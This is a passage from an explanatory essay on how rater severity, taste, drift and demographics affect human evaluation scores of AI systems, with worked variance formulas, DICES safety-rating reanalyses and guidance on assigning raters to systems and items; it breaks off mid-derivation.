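# Separating the rater from the system in human evaluations of AI

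## What a human rating of an AI system contains

A human evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system combines people's judgments of the system's output, or measurements of its effect on them, into a score. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use them to compare systems on qualities that automatic tests capture badly, such as helpfulness, empathy or persuasiveness. A rater is anyone whose response goes into the score, and an item is the prompt, document, conversation or claim on which the rater encounters the system's output. Every rating comes from one system, one item and one rater, although a leaderboard usually lists only the systems.

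In the simplest arrangement, raters give each output a number. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) describes a typical case, an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including differently trained models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. In other evaluations, raters choose between outputs. For *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, 15 annotators compared pairs of replies to the same conversation, some from people and some from 16 language models, and marked which felt more supportive. A statistical model then converted the wins and losses into one strength score per system.

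A human rating of an AI system's output depends on the rater as well as the text. In *Rater effects*, which is about examinations, Eckes (2017) describes raters who "actively construct an evaluation of the performance" from their professional experience, their expectations and their reading of the scale's categories. Two competent people can therefore give the same output different scores without either making a mistake.

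Differences between raters can explain far more of the variance in scores than the system itself does. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted by voice and video between March and August 2026. Human reviewers scored the recordings in batches, about one every two weeks. The batch, which stands for whatever changed in the agent over time, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised the figure to 16.2%. The study covered one agent at different dates rather than several agents, but comparing two dates poses the same difficulty as comparing two systems.

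### The score as a sum

Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, splits the error in a measurement into its sources. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, sets it out for people who write essays on several prompts and raters who score the essays. With AI systems in the place of the writers and items in the place of the prompts, a single score y is

y = μ + s + i + r + (s × r) + (i × r) + (s × i) + e

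The sign × marks a pairing and not a multiplication: (s × r) is a separate amount for each pair of system and rater.

The first term, μ, is the average score over all systems, items and raters. The system effect s, which most evaluations are meant to measure, is how far above or below μ a system's average would be if every rater in the population scored it on every item. The item effect i is positive for prompts on which systems generally score well, such as easy factual questions, and negative for hard ones. The rater effect r is how far one rater's average is above or below the average of all raters, so a harsh rater has a negative r.

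The paired terms account for effects that the single terms miss. A rater who likes terse answers scores a terse system higher than her general harshness and the system's general quality would predict, and (s × r) is the difference. A physician may grade medical answers more harshly than other raters do but grade cooking advice the same way, and (i × r) reflects this. A system that writes good code and poor verse has a large positive (s × i) on coding prompts and a large negative one on verse prompts.

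Error, e, is the remainder. It includes the three-way combination of system, item and rater, which is indistinguishable from noise when each rater scores each output once. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates three sources of variation in human ratings: different readings of the task, lapses of attention, and forced choice, where a rater finds two options reasonable but the form allows only one. Lapses belong in e, but a rater's own reading of the task does not, because it persists from one rating to the next and, with enough ratings per person, will show up in r or in one of the paired terms.

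### How raters differ

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters to the same outputs; leniency is the opposite. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles in industrial psychology and found that some defined severity against a true level of performance and others against the midpoint of the scale. Neither standard suits AI evaluation, because the true score can't be known and there is no reason to expect an average system to score at the midpoint. That leaves the comparison with other raters, which corresponds to r in the sum.

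Zhang and Esposito found a large difference in severity between two reviewers who scored the same batches. One gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other on the overall index. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations on latency, where a reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 on conversation structure. Yet the stricter reviewer flagged critical failures less often, in 2.0% of his recordings compared with his colleague's 5.0%. Severity therefore depends on the question as well as the rater, so a single severity figure per rater may be too coarse.

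Differences between raters are not always large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, reports that two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while scores from a panel of language models spread over 15 to 33% of the range on the same essays. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters scored each attribute of model-written code against fixed rubrics without knowing which model had written it. The variance between raters was 0.0014, compared with an error variance of 2.80. This suggests only that the raters were similarly severe, because the analysis gave each rater only a personal baseline and would have counted a rater's preference for one model's code as error.

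Centrality is a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale, and extremity is the opposite. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Saal and colleagues warn against confusing centrality with restriction of range, a clustering of scores around any point, high or low. The additive model has no separate term for centrality, because the rater shrinks scores toward the midpoint instead of shifting them by a constant. If a rater halves every distance from 4, outputs that other raters would score 6 and 3 get 5 and 3.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. The model can capture this only through the paired terms, so a habit of scale use can be mistaken for a difference of opinion about the systems.

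Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer affects their ratings of separate dimensions, as when a rater who finds an answer charming also marks it up for accuracy. Eckes and Jin (2022) list the usual signs, which are high correlations between criteria and little spread across the criteria within one performance. These signs can also appear when a system really is good at everything. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) describes this true halo as so hard to separate from the illusory kind that it proposes a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. In an AI evaluation, one person's four ratings of the same summary may therefore provide much less evidence than four independent ratings.

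Drift is change in a rater over time, through practice, fatigue or a shifting standard. The dataset behind *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) records the order in which crowd workers each labeled 200 images. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another, who passed the attention checks, improved, held steady for most of the session, declined and partly recovered. The study picked these workers because they drifted, so they illustrate drift but don't show how common it is. A rater's standard can also shift on questions that have no right answer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one annotator labeled 5.6% of a group of items "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, with no trend within either batch. Because the items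 were in random order, the change was spread over all the groups the study compared, so it affected the comparisons less than the absolute rates. But if every rater drifts in the same direction, no one can tell from scores on different dates whether the raters or the system changed, as Zhang and Esposito acknowledge of their own data.

The remaining difference between raters is in which systems they prefer. If one person likes caution and another finds it evasive, they will order a cautious and a bold system differently even if they agree on the general level of scores. This rater-by-system interaction (s × r) is the difference in how raters rank or space the systems after differences in severity are removed. Halo can contribute to it, because a rater whose general fondness for a system raises all of its marks produces this kind of interaction. Saal and colleagues report that some researchers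 have treated an interaction between raters and the people they rate as a sign of halo, which others consider an oversimplification.

### Two raters, two systems

Differences in rater severity, as distinct from taste, can create a gap between systems' scores. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, and the average rater would give each a 5 on a 7-point scale. Rater 1 is harsh by half a point and rater 2 is lenient by half a point. If rater 1 scores only A and rater 2 scores only B, A receives 4.5 and B receives 5.5. This one-point gap comes entirely from the raters. Rating more items would not remove it, because rater 1 takes half a point off every answer from A.

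If both people rate both systems, each system gets one harsh and one lenient score, both average 5, and the gap disappears. The raters might also differ in taste, with rater 1 preferring A by 0.6 and rater 2 preferring B by 0.2. Each preference raises the preferred system's score by half that amount and lowers the other's by the same half.

| Case | System | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
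| Severity only | A | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Severity only | B | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Severity and taste | A | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Severity and taste | B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

A now leads by 0.2 on average, because rater 1 prefers A by 0.6 and rater 2 prefers B by 0.2. If both raters had rater 1's taste, A would lead by 0.6, and if both had rater 2's, B would lead by 0.2. Adding a third rater who prefers B by 0.4 would reduce A's lead to zero.

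Whether A's lead of 0.2 is an error depends on whom the two raters represent. If they are the only people who will ever use the systems, the lead is correct, because A does suit them slightly better on average. If they are a sample from a larger population whose tastes balance out, the lead is due to which raters happened to be hired.

### What design can cancel

The same reasoning holds for any number of raters and items. When every rater scores both systems on the same items, the terms μ, i, r and (i × r) enter both averages in equal amounts and disappear on subtraction. The difference between the averages is then

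(s of A − s of B) + the average difference in (s × r) over raters + the average difference in (s × i) over items + the average difference in e

Severity drops out completely, even with two raters, but taste remains, because each rater's preference for A over B is itself a difference between the systems' scores. If such preferences have a standard deviation of 0.4 across the rater population, their average over n randomly drawn raters has a standard deviation of 0.4/√n, which is 0.28 for two raters and 0.10 for sixteen. Rating more items does not reduce it. In Brennan's invented essay data, going from three prompts to six, with two raters throughout, lowers the error variance in comparisons between writers from .09 to .055, but the .02 that comes from raters ranking the writers differently does not change.

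The two kinds of rater difference therefore need different remedies. An evaluator can cancel a main effect of raters through the study's design, but can only average an interaction over more raters or report who prefers which system and by how much. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) examined three people's ratings of eight models and found that the winner depended on who was on the panel, even though every rater had rated every system.

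The cancellation applies only to comparisons, not to the scores themselves. Two harsh raters would give A and B 4.5 each, so the gap of zero would be correct but both scores would be too low. The cancellation also assumes that a harsh rater subtracts the same amount everywhere, which fails at the end of a scale. Many of the raters in the summarization data gave 7s freely, and a rater who gives two outputs the top mark hides any difference between them.

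Differences in rater severity do not cancel out when raters are spread unevenly across what is being compared. The stricter reviewer in Zhang and Esposito's study joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. As a result, the raw average score was almost flat over the whole period, rising 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjusting for the reviewers. The firm could have concluded from its raw scores that months of engineering had not improved the system.

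### Rater disposition in four kinds of evaluation

Rater disposition is what a person brings to a rating regardless of the system, plus that person's tastes among systems. In helpfulness ratings it consists of severity, scale use, taste and expectation. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated the model's ability. Before using the model, people who had read an overstatement rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read an understatement rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description had not affected the quality of the work. Changes in people's impressions were related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not to how well they had done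 on the tasks. Raters who see unlabeled outputs have less basis for expectations than these participants, who believed they knew which model they were using.

In deception detection, a rater judges whether a statement is a lie or whether a conversation partner is a machine. The rater's disposition consists of sensitivity, which is the ability to tell the two classes apart, and a criterion, which is a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the evidence. A trusting rater believes most lies from any system, so a system can look skilled at lying because its raters were trusting.

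A persuasion experiment usually measures how much a participant's belief changes after an exchange with the system. Participants start with different opinions and differ in how readily they change them, and some would have changed their minds after reading almost anything. Each participant usually discusses a given question with only one system, because a belief that one system has already changed can't serve as the baseline for another.

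In red teaming, people attack a system to draw harmful output from it, so the results also depend on the attacker's skill and persistence. An expert attacker makes every system look less safe, much as a harsh rater makes every system look worse. If an attacker's favorite technique works on one system but not on another, there is an interaction between attacker and system. The person who then judges whether the output is harmful also has their own level of severity, so a single score can reflect the traits of two people.

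## Whose judgment the score should represent

In the example with two raters and two systems, whether A's lead of 0.2 was an error depended on whom the raters represented. An evaluator has to decide whom raters should represent before hiring them. The score should remove disagreement that arises because some raters are wrong. But if raters disagree because they hold different views, and the evaluation is about those views, removing the disagreement discards part of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

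### Error or difference of view

Treating variation as error makes most sense when a question has an answer that doesn't depend on the raters. If a chatbot gives the correct date of a treaty and one rater in five marks it wrong, that rater has made a mistake, and the remedy is a reference book rather than a more varied panel. Similarly, if a company's written policy forbids its chatbot to endorse products, a rater who sees no harm in endorsements should still mark one as a violation. Variation can also come from some raters not reading what they rate, and calling their answers a perspective would excuse careless work. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, deliberately speak of diversity among raters instead of bias, but even they removed 19 of the 123 raters in one dataset for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

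An offensiveness rating can be checked against little besides people's reactions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. The unsafe share was 36% among the 25 White raters and 70% among the 23 Black raters, so a majority vote would give opposite results in the two groups. It is hard to say which group was wrong. A panel made up mostly of White raters would have passed the reply, and the final label would not have shown that most Black raters objected. Homan and colleagues chose this striking example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such disagreement occurs.

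Research on language data has moved toward this second position. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey the change from treating disagreement as noise to modeling it as a difference in interpretation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between AI replies. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The share of error could be much higher in a fact-checking task, which leaves less room for taste.

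Both kinds of variation usually occur in the same data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreement over safety labels to raters who misunderstood the task, ambiguous policies, and groups that prioritized different safety concerns. An evaluator can retrain a confused rater and rewrite an ambiguous policy, but neither step will remove a difference in values. Showing raters the same item twice helps expose lapses of attention but doesn't distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference in values, so evaluators may also want to ask raters for their reasons.

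*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test that splits the variation in labels into item difficulty, lasting differences between raters, and interactions between raters and items. Under this test, more than trivial interactions make the assumption of one true label harder to defend. In the paper's case study, raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task that researchers once considered objective. The labels fitted a separate truth for each rater better than a shared one. The test can show that disagreement is systematic, but two people who misread the instructions in different ways would also produce a systematic interaction.

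| Question about an output | What variation between raters mostly is | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Is this date correct? | Error | Anyone able to check it |
| Does this reply break the written policy? | Error, if the policy is clear | People trained in the policy |
| Is this joke offensive? | Difference of view | People likely to hear it, including those it targets |
| Is this medical answer helpful? | Both | Clinicians for accuracy, patients for clarity |

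As the last row suggests, an evaluator can often avoid the dilemma by splitting a mixed question in two.

### From the choice to a population of raters

Treating variation among raters as error or as perspective also determines the target population, the people whose average judgment the score should estimate. If the variation is error, the target is everyone competent to answer, and the evaluator can use whichever of them are most accurate. If it is a difference of view, the target is a particular public, such as a product's users or a country's adults, and the raters have to resemble it. A rater's severity is also relative to this population. Someone who looks harsh beside other crowd workers may be typical of the trust and safety staff who write the rules.

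Changing the population of raters can change the result a great deal. In the DICES data, a safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations that both had judged. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%, so the expert's overall unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher. A company has reason to prefer the expert's figure if it wants to know how often its chatbot breaks policy, and the crowd's figure if it wants to know how often most people would object.

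Choosing experts doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three expert raters scored AI replies on a 5-point scale, and the most lenient averaged 0.55 points above the strictest. The lenient rater gave 170 replies a 4 for keeping appropriate boundaries, and the strict rater gave 163 of those replies a 2. The study attributes this to different clinical standards. Averaging the two scores to 3 would represent neither rater's judgment, so an evaluator would have to decide which standard the product should meet.

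Some researchers account for the target population when they recruit raters. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) recruited raters to judge the safety of AI-generated images for the DIVE dataset, with 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. This provides enough raters to study small groups. But a plain average over all the raters gives the 30 combinations roughly equal weight, which does not match the population of any country.

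### What the DICES ratings say about groups

DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, is the main public resource for studying how raters' backgrounds affect safety ratings of a chatbot. People tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns, and raters judged its last reply. Raters answered 16 or 24 specific questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy, and a "yes" to any question counted the whole conversation as unsafe for that rater. The first of the two sets has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India who each saw only some of the conversations. The second has 350 conversations with about 120 ratings each, from American raters who each judged all of them. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item.

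A 2025 conference paper reanalyzed the smaller set, using the 104 raters who passed the quality checks and their 36,400 ratings. Asian raters called 39.1% of conversations unsafe and White raters 28.7%. The figure was 33.9% for everyone else, a category that combines Black, Latino and multiracial raters. The authors then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which puts rater severity and the conversations on one log-odds scale, and reported these effects of race:

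| Effect on the log-odds of an "unsafe" rating | Coefficient | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| White compared with Asian raters | −1.05 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| Other compared with Asian raters | −0.73 | 0.38 | 0.059 |
| Other raters, extra effect on miscellaneous topics | +0.57 | 0.23 | 0.013 |
| White raters, extra effect on health topics | +0.68 | 0.39 | 0.076 |
| Other raters, extra effect on political topics | +0.47 | 0.25 | 0.062 |

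The evidence here is weaker than the paper's phrase "significant racial disparities" suggests. Three of the five p-values, which give the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, are above the usual threshold of 0.05. The model also has 14 coefficients that involve race, two for the groups and twelve for their combinations with topics. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0036, and none of the five is near that level. The first coefficient means that a White rater's odds of saying "unsafe" were about 0.35 times an Asian rater's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.88. That figure applies only to the baseline topic, gender and sexuality, because the model lets the effect of race vary by topic.

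The model also seems to have used far fewer than 36,400 ratings. The paper reports two measures of fit, an AIC of 9,716.9 and a BIC of 9,933.2. Both start from the same measure of misfit and add a penalty for each of the model's k parameters. The penalty is 2 per parameter in the AIC and ln n in the BIC, where n is the number of ratings, so

BIC − AIC = k(ln n − 2)

With three racial groups, seven topics and two genders, the published equation has 30 parameters. The difference of 216.3 then gives ln n = 9.21, or n = 10,000. With 36,400 ratings, no whole number of parameters would produce that difference. The authors probably fitted the model to a sample of 10,000 ratings, although they don't mention doing so.

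The same paper simulated teams of raters by drawing them repeatedly from the real data. Mean reliability, based on agreement within the team, rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 65.8% for six, 69.0% for eight and 70.3% for ten. Only two of the 12 team compositions reached 70%: a team of ten with four Asian, three White and three other raters, and a team of eight with three Asian, two White and three other raters. The paper recommends diverse teams of eight to ten. But the more diverse teams also tended to be larger, so the simulation doesn't separate the benefit of diversity from that of size. Agreement is also an odd goal if the purpose of a diverse team is to hear different views.

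Homan and colleagues had earlier analyzed both DICES sets together, with 252 raters and 101,286 ratings. After accounting for differences between individual raters and conversations, they found no clear effect of race alone, but they did find effects of race combined with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. If these results hold, a single rate for "Asian" raters may average over people who differ in opposite directions. The analysis also found a strong effect of age, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. One passage reports fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, and another reports more "unsafe" ratings from younger raters. Some subgroups were tiny. The whole dataset includes only ten Indigenous raters, and the estimate that those with a high-school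 education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content has a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71.

Individual raters differ at least as much as these groups do. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues compared how five randomly chosen DICES raters rated 100 conversations. The raters' severity spanned 2.49 log-odds units, more than twice the estimated gap between White and Asian raters. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from models that used different sets of questions.

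### Fifty ratings from one person

The standard errors in the DICES reanalysis are large because its model includes an intercept for each rater, a personal baseline that accounts for a lasting tendency to say "unsafe" more or less often than others do. Without the intercepts, the same data would have looked far more conclusive. The 21 Asian raters supplied 7,350 ratings and the 25 White raters 8,750. If every rating were independent, the gap of 10.4 percentage points between the groups would have a standard error of 0.7 points, and chance could be ruled out. But one unusually strict person among the 21 contributes 350 strict ratings, which are mostly evidence about that person rather than about Asian raters in general. If individual rates of saying "unsafe" had a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the standard error of the gap would be 5.9 points, and the gap would be only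 1.8 standard errors wide.

This mistake affected a well-known result about offensive language. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 13,036 offensiveness ratings of online comments from 262 people for a dataset called POPQUORN. Their regression, which allowed for differences between comments but not between raters, found significant effects of race, age and gender. When Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reproduced the analysis, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were significant, but none were after they added an intercept for each rater.

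| POPQUORN coefficient (5-point scale) | Without rater intercepts | With rater intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 0.18 (standard error 0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| Age 60–64 | 0.20 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.18) |

The coefficients barely moved, but their standard errors grew about 3.6 times. A standard formula from survey sampling explains the growth. When each person gives m ratings, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be for independent ratings by a factor of

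1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variance, after allowing for differences between items, that comes from lasting differences between people. Leaving out the rater intercept means assuming that ρ is zero. In POPQUORN, m is about 50 and the variance grew about 12.7 times (3.6 squared, before rounding), which implies a ρ of about 0.24. One person's 50 ratings therefore gave about as much information about groups as four ratings from four different people.

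None of this proves that the groups are alike. Maurer and colleagues also found that some differences depended on the text. In their main model, which also included rater intercepts, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In POPQUORN, the estimate for Hispanic raters is still −0.40, with a 95% interval from about −0.94 to 0.15, so a sizable difference remains possible. The dataset has too few raters to tell whether there is one. Recruiting more people is therefore better for comparing groups than getting more ratings from each person. The same reasoning applies to tests between systems that treat raters as a random factor.

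### Whether groups use the scale in the same way

A gap between groups' scores can also arise because people use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, using prompts paired with AI-generated images. Crowd raters had scored each pair from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and five experts following fixed guidelines had labeled it safe or unsafe. The researchers took each demographic group's most common score for each pair and tested whether the group gave higher scores to the pairs that experts called unsafe. They also tested whether experts were more likely to call a pair unsafe with each step up in the group's score.

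Latino and East Asian groups separated safe from unsafe pairs about as well as the others, but their higher scores tracked the experts' judgments least closely. Among East Asian raters, the share of pairs that experts considered unsafe did not consistently increase as scores rose from 1 to 3. Averaging such scores across groups treats a 3 from one group as equal to a 3 from another, even though they carry different information. A safe-or-unsafe split would reduce this problem.

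The experts' guidelines set the standard of comparison, so a group that ranks harms differently from the guidelines would get the same low result as one that picks numbers carelessly. The low results for these groups therefore don't establish that they use the scale badly. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate scale use from perception, and they propose using the rest of the crowd as the reference in future work. Adjusting scores for habits of scale use makes them more comparable, but adjusting them for a different view of harm removes the perspective that the evaluator recruited the group to provide.

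### Reweighting to a population

When the available raters don't match the target population, an evaluator can give underrepresented groups more weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) borrows this method from survey research to train models that detect offensive language. It recommends identifying the characteristics that affect both who becomes a rater and how they rate, collecting this information from the raters, and weighting them to match a census or a high-quality survey. In its experiments, training on an unrepresentative pool made the models worse. Duplicating ratings from underrepresented groups, a simple form of weighting, improved the models' calibration without any new ratings.

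The three DICES rates show how this works for an evaluation score. The reweighted rate is each group's rate multiplied by its share of the target population, added up. For an invented population that is 10% Asian, 60% White and 30% other, it is

0.10 × 39.1 + 0.60 × 28.7 + 0.30 × 33.9 = 31.3%

| Population | Asian | White | Other | Unsafe rate | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
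| DICES raters, unweighted | 20% | 24% | 56% | 33.7% | 104 |
| Invented mix 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 31.3% | 61 |
| Invented mix 2 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 36.5% | 52 |

With the same replies and ratings, the chatbot looks 5.2 points less safe for the second mix than for the first. The last column shows how much precision is lost, assuming that raters vary by the same amount within each group. In mix 1, 25 White raters carry 60% of the weight, so their individual quirks count for more, and the average is only as precise as one from 61 equally weighted people. Reweighting also doesn't correct errors in the group rates. If the 10.4-point gap between White and Asian raters is partly due to which 46 people were hired, that chance difference will still affect the reweighted score.

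When the same raters judge both systems, their severity cancels out, so reweighting the rater groups changes the comparison only if the groups differ in their preferences between the systems. DICES can't show whether groups would disagree about which of two systems is safer, because all of its conversations come from one chatbot.

The larger limitation is that weights act on groups, while most of the variation is between people in the same group. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalyzed eight safety datasets with models that included an intercept for each rater and each item. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average, and by 7.41% in the larger DICES set. The remaining 95% or so lies within demographic groups, so weights based on those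 groups can't adjust for it. For example, two White raters of the same age and gender may disagree completely, and increasing both their weights by the same factor doesn't show whose judgment is closer to that of the White population as a whole.

A single reweighted rate can also hide disagreement about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into four cultural quadrants by whether their countries lean traditional or secular and whether they prioritize survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one quadrant. The share fell to about 3% under a threshold that required more certainty. One such item was a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries marked it as harmful, while all five from traditional, self-expressive countries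 did. Any set of weights reduces those 13 ratings to a single rate, so an evaluator who wants readers to see the split has to publish each group's rate alongside the average.

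## Assigning raters to systems and items

After deciding whom the raters should represent, an evaluator decides who scores which outputs. This assignment determines which terms of the additive model cancel when the evaluator subtracts one system's average from another's. Many publications don't report the assignment. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations of text summarization and found that only 26 described their design in full. A paper that reports three ratings for each of 100 summaries may have used three raters, too few to reveal much about raters in general, or 300 raters who scored one summary each.

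### Random assignment

Suppose staff who are free on Monday rate system A, and contractors who start on Thursday rate system B. Any difference in severity between staff and contractors then becomes a difference between A and B. Random assignment makes both systems equally likely to get the harsher raters. Rater severity, r, still affects the comparison, since A may get harsher raters by chance, but the standard error accounts for this. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) warns that nonrandom assignment generally biases the comparison. Random assignment leaves every term of the model in place as chance error, and its main drawback is that raters can't choose their own tasks.

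When raters choose their own tasks, fast raters can also end up supplying most of the ratings. If one of ten raters supplies half the ratings and the other nine split the rest equally, differences between raters add as much uncertainty to the average as they would with only 3.6 raters sharing the work equally.

### Crossing raters with systems

In a crossed design every rater rates every system, so rater severity, r, cancels when systems are compared. The gain in precision follows from the additive model. Let σ²_r be the variance of severity across raters, σ²_sr the variance of the rater-by-system effects, and σ²_e the error variance of a single rating. The derivation ignores item effects, which are added later.

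Suppose first that each rater sees one system. A rater who scores m outputs from A has an average of μ + s + r + (s × r) plus the mean of m errors. Across raters, this average has a variance of σ²_r + σ²_sr + σ²_e/m, and averaging over n raters divides it by n. System B has n raters of its own. The variances of independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other, so the variance of the difference between A and B is

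2(σ²_r + σ²_sr + σ²_e/m)/n

If each rater sees both systems, the evaluator can subtract each rater's average for B from the same rater's average for A. The rater's severity is in both averages and disappears. Two rater-by-system effects and two mean errors remain, with a variance of 2σ²_sr + 2σ²_e/m for one rater. Over n raters, the variance of the difference is

2(σ²_sr + σ²_e/m)/n

Take σ²_r = 0.5, σ²_sr = 0.1, σ²_e/m = 0.05 and n = 10. The variance is 0.13 when each rater sees one system and 0.03 when each sees both. The standard errors are the square roots, about 0.36 and 0.17. The one-system design also needs twice as many people for the same number of ratings. If the evaluator hires all 20 people for the crossed design and gives each of them half as many items, the standard error falls further:

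| Design (same total number of ratings) | Raters | Standard error of A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater sees one system | 20 | 0.36 |
| Each rater sees both systems | 10 | 0.17 |
| Each rater sees both systems, on half as many items | 20 | 0.14 |

If each rater saw only one system, it would take 88 raters to match the precision of ten who see both. More items per rater would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error from 0.36 to 0.35. For statistical power, Judd and colleagues therefore advise always using a crossed design when there is a choice.

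Having every rater score every system does not remove differences in raters' taste. Only a larger panel can average these out, and they can be a larger problem than the differences that crossing removes. In the panel that Sadab and Sakhawat analyzed, raters' disagreements about the systems were larger than the differences between the systems. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' behavior across items increases the number of raters needed.

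The drawback of crossing is that raters judge each system alongside the others. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, quotes the organizers of an annual machine translation competition as observing that judges adjust their use of the scale to the general quality they see. A mediocre translation may therefore score lower in a batch of excellent translations than in a weaker one. To address this, the organizers put the same proportion of every system's translations into each batch, so that a harsh judge or a strong batch would affect all systems equally.

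### Same raters, same items

Equal proportions remove r from the comparison but not the item terms, because a rater may get A's answer to an easy prompt and B's answer to a hard one. When the rater scores both systems on the same prompt, i and (i × r) cancel as well. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured what each step adds. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three people scoring every system's translation of each document, and drew simulated evaluations from these data under three rules:

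- no constraint on who rates what;
- each rater gets equally many outputs from each system, possibly from different documents;
- one rater scores all systems' translations of a document.

An evaluation counted as stable if every significant difference between systems had the same direction when the evaluation was repeated. Giving each rater equal numbers of items from each system made rankings much more stable than assigning items without constraint. Giving one rater all translations of a document generally made rankings more stable still, and roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with no constraint. The method has since spread. For example, the study *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) had the same three annotators rate all systems' translations of each document.

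Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. In their English-to-Chinese data, rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work, while in their English-to-German data, rankings were more stable when raters did equal shares. They still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training. A ranking that depends mainly on two raters' taste may be easy to reproduce with the same two raters even if it is wrong for everyone else.

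Using the same items for both systems usually helps, even apart from the question of raters. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that, in theory, the gain depends on how the two systems' scores vary together. If a text that is hard for one system is also hard for the other, the shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are compared. Shared items were generally more efficient on six datasets from the translation competition, which has used both shared and separate items over the years.

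### Giving each rater different items

Using the same items for every system still leaves error from the system-by-item interaction (s × i), the tendency of some prompts to suit one system. Only using more prompts can reduce this error, and the evaluator can do so without collecting more ratings by giving each rater a separate set. This design is also nested, but the items are nested within raters, while the raters remain crossed with the systems.

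With K different items in the whole study and a variance of σ²_si for the system-by-item effects, the variance of the difference between two systems becomes

2(σ²_sr/n + σ²_si/K + σ²_e/(nm))

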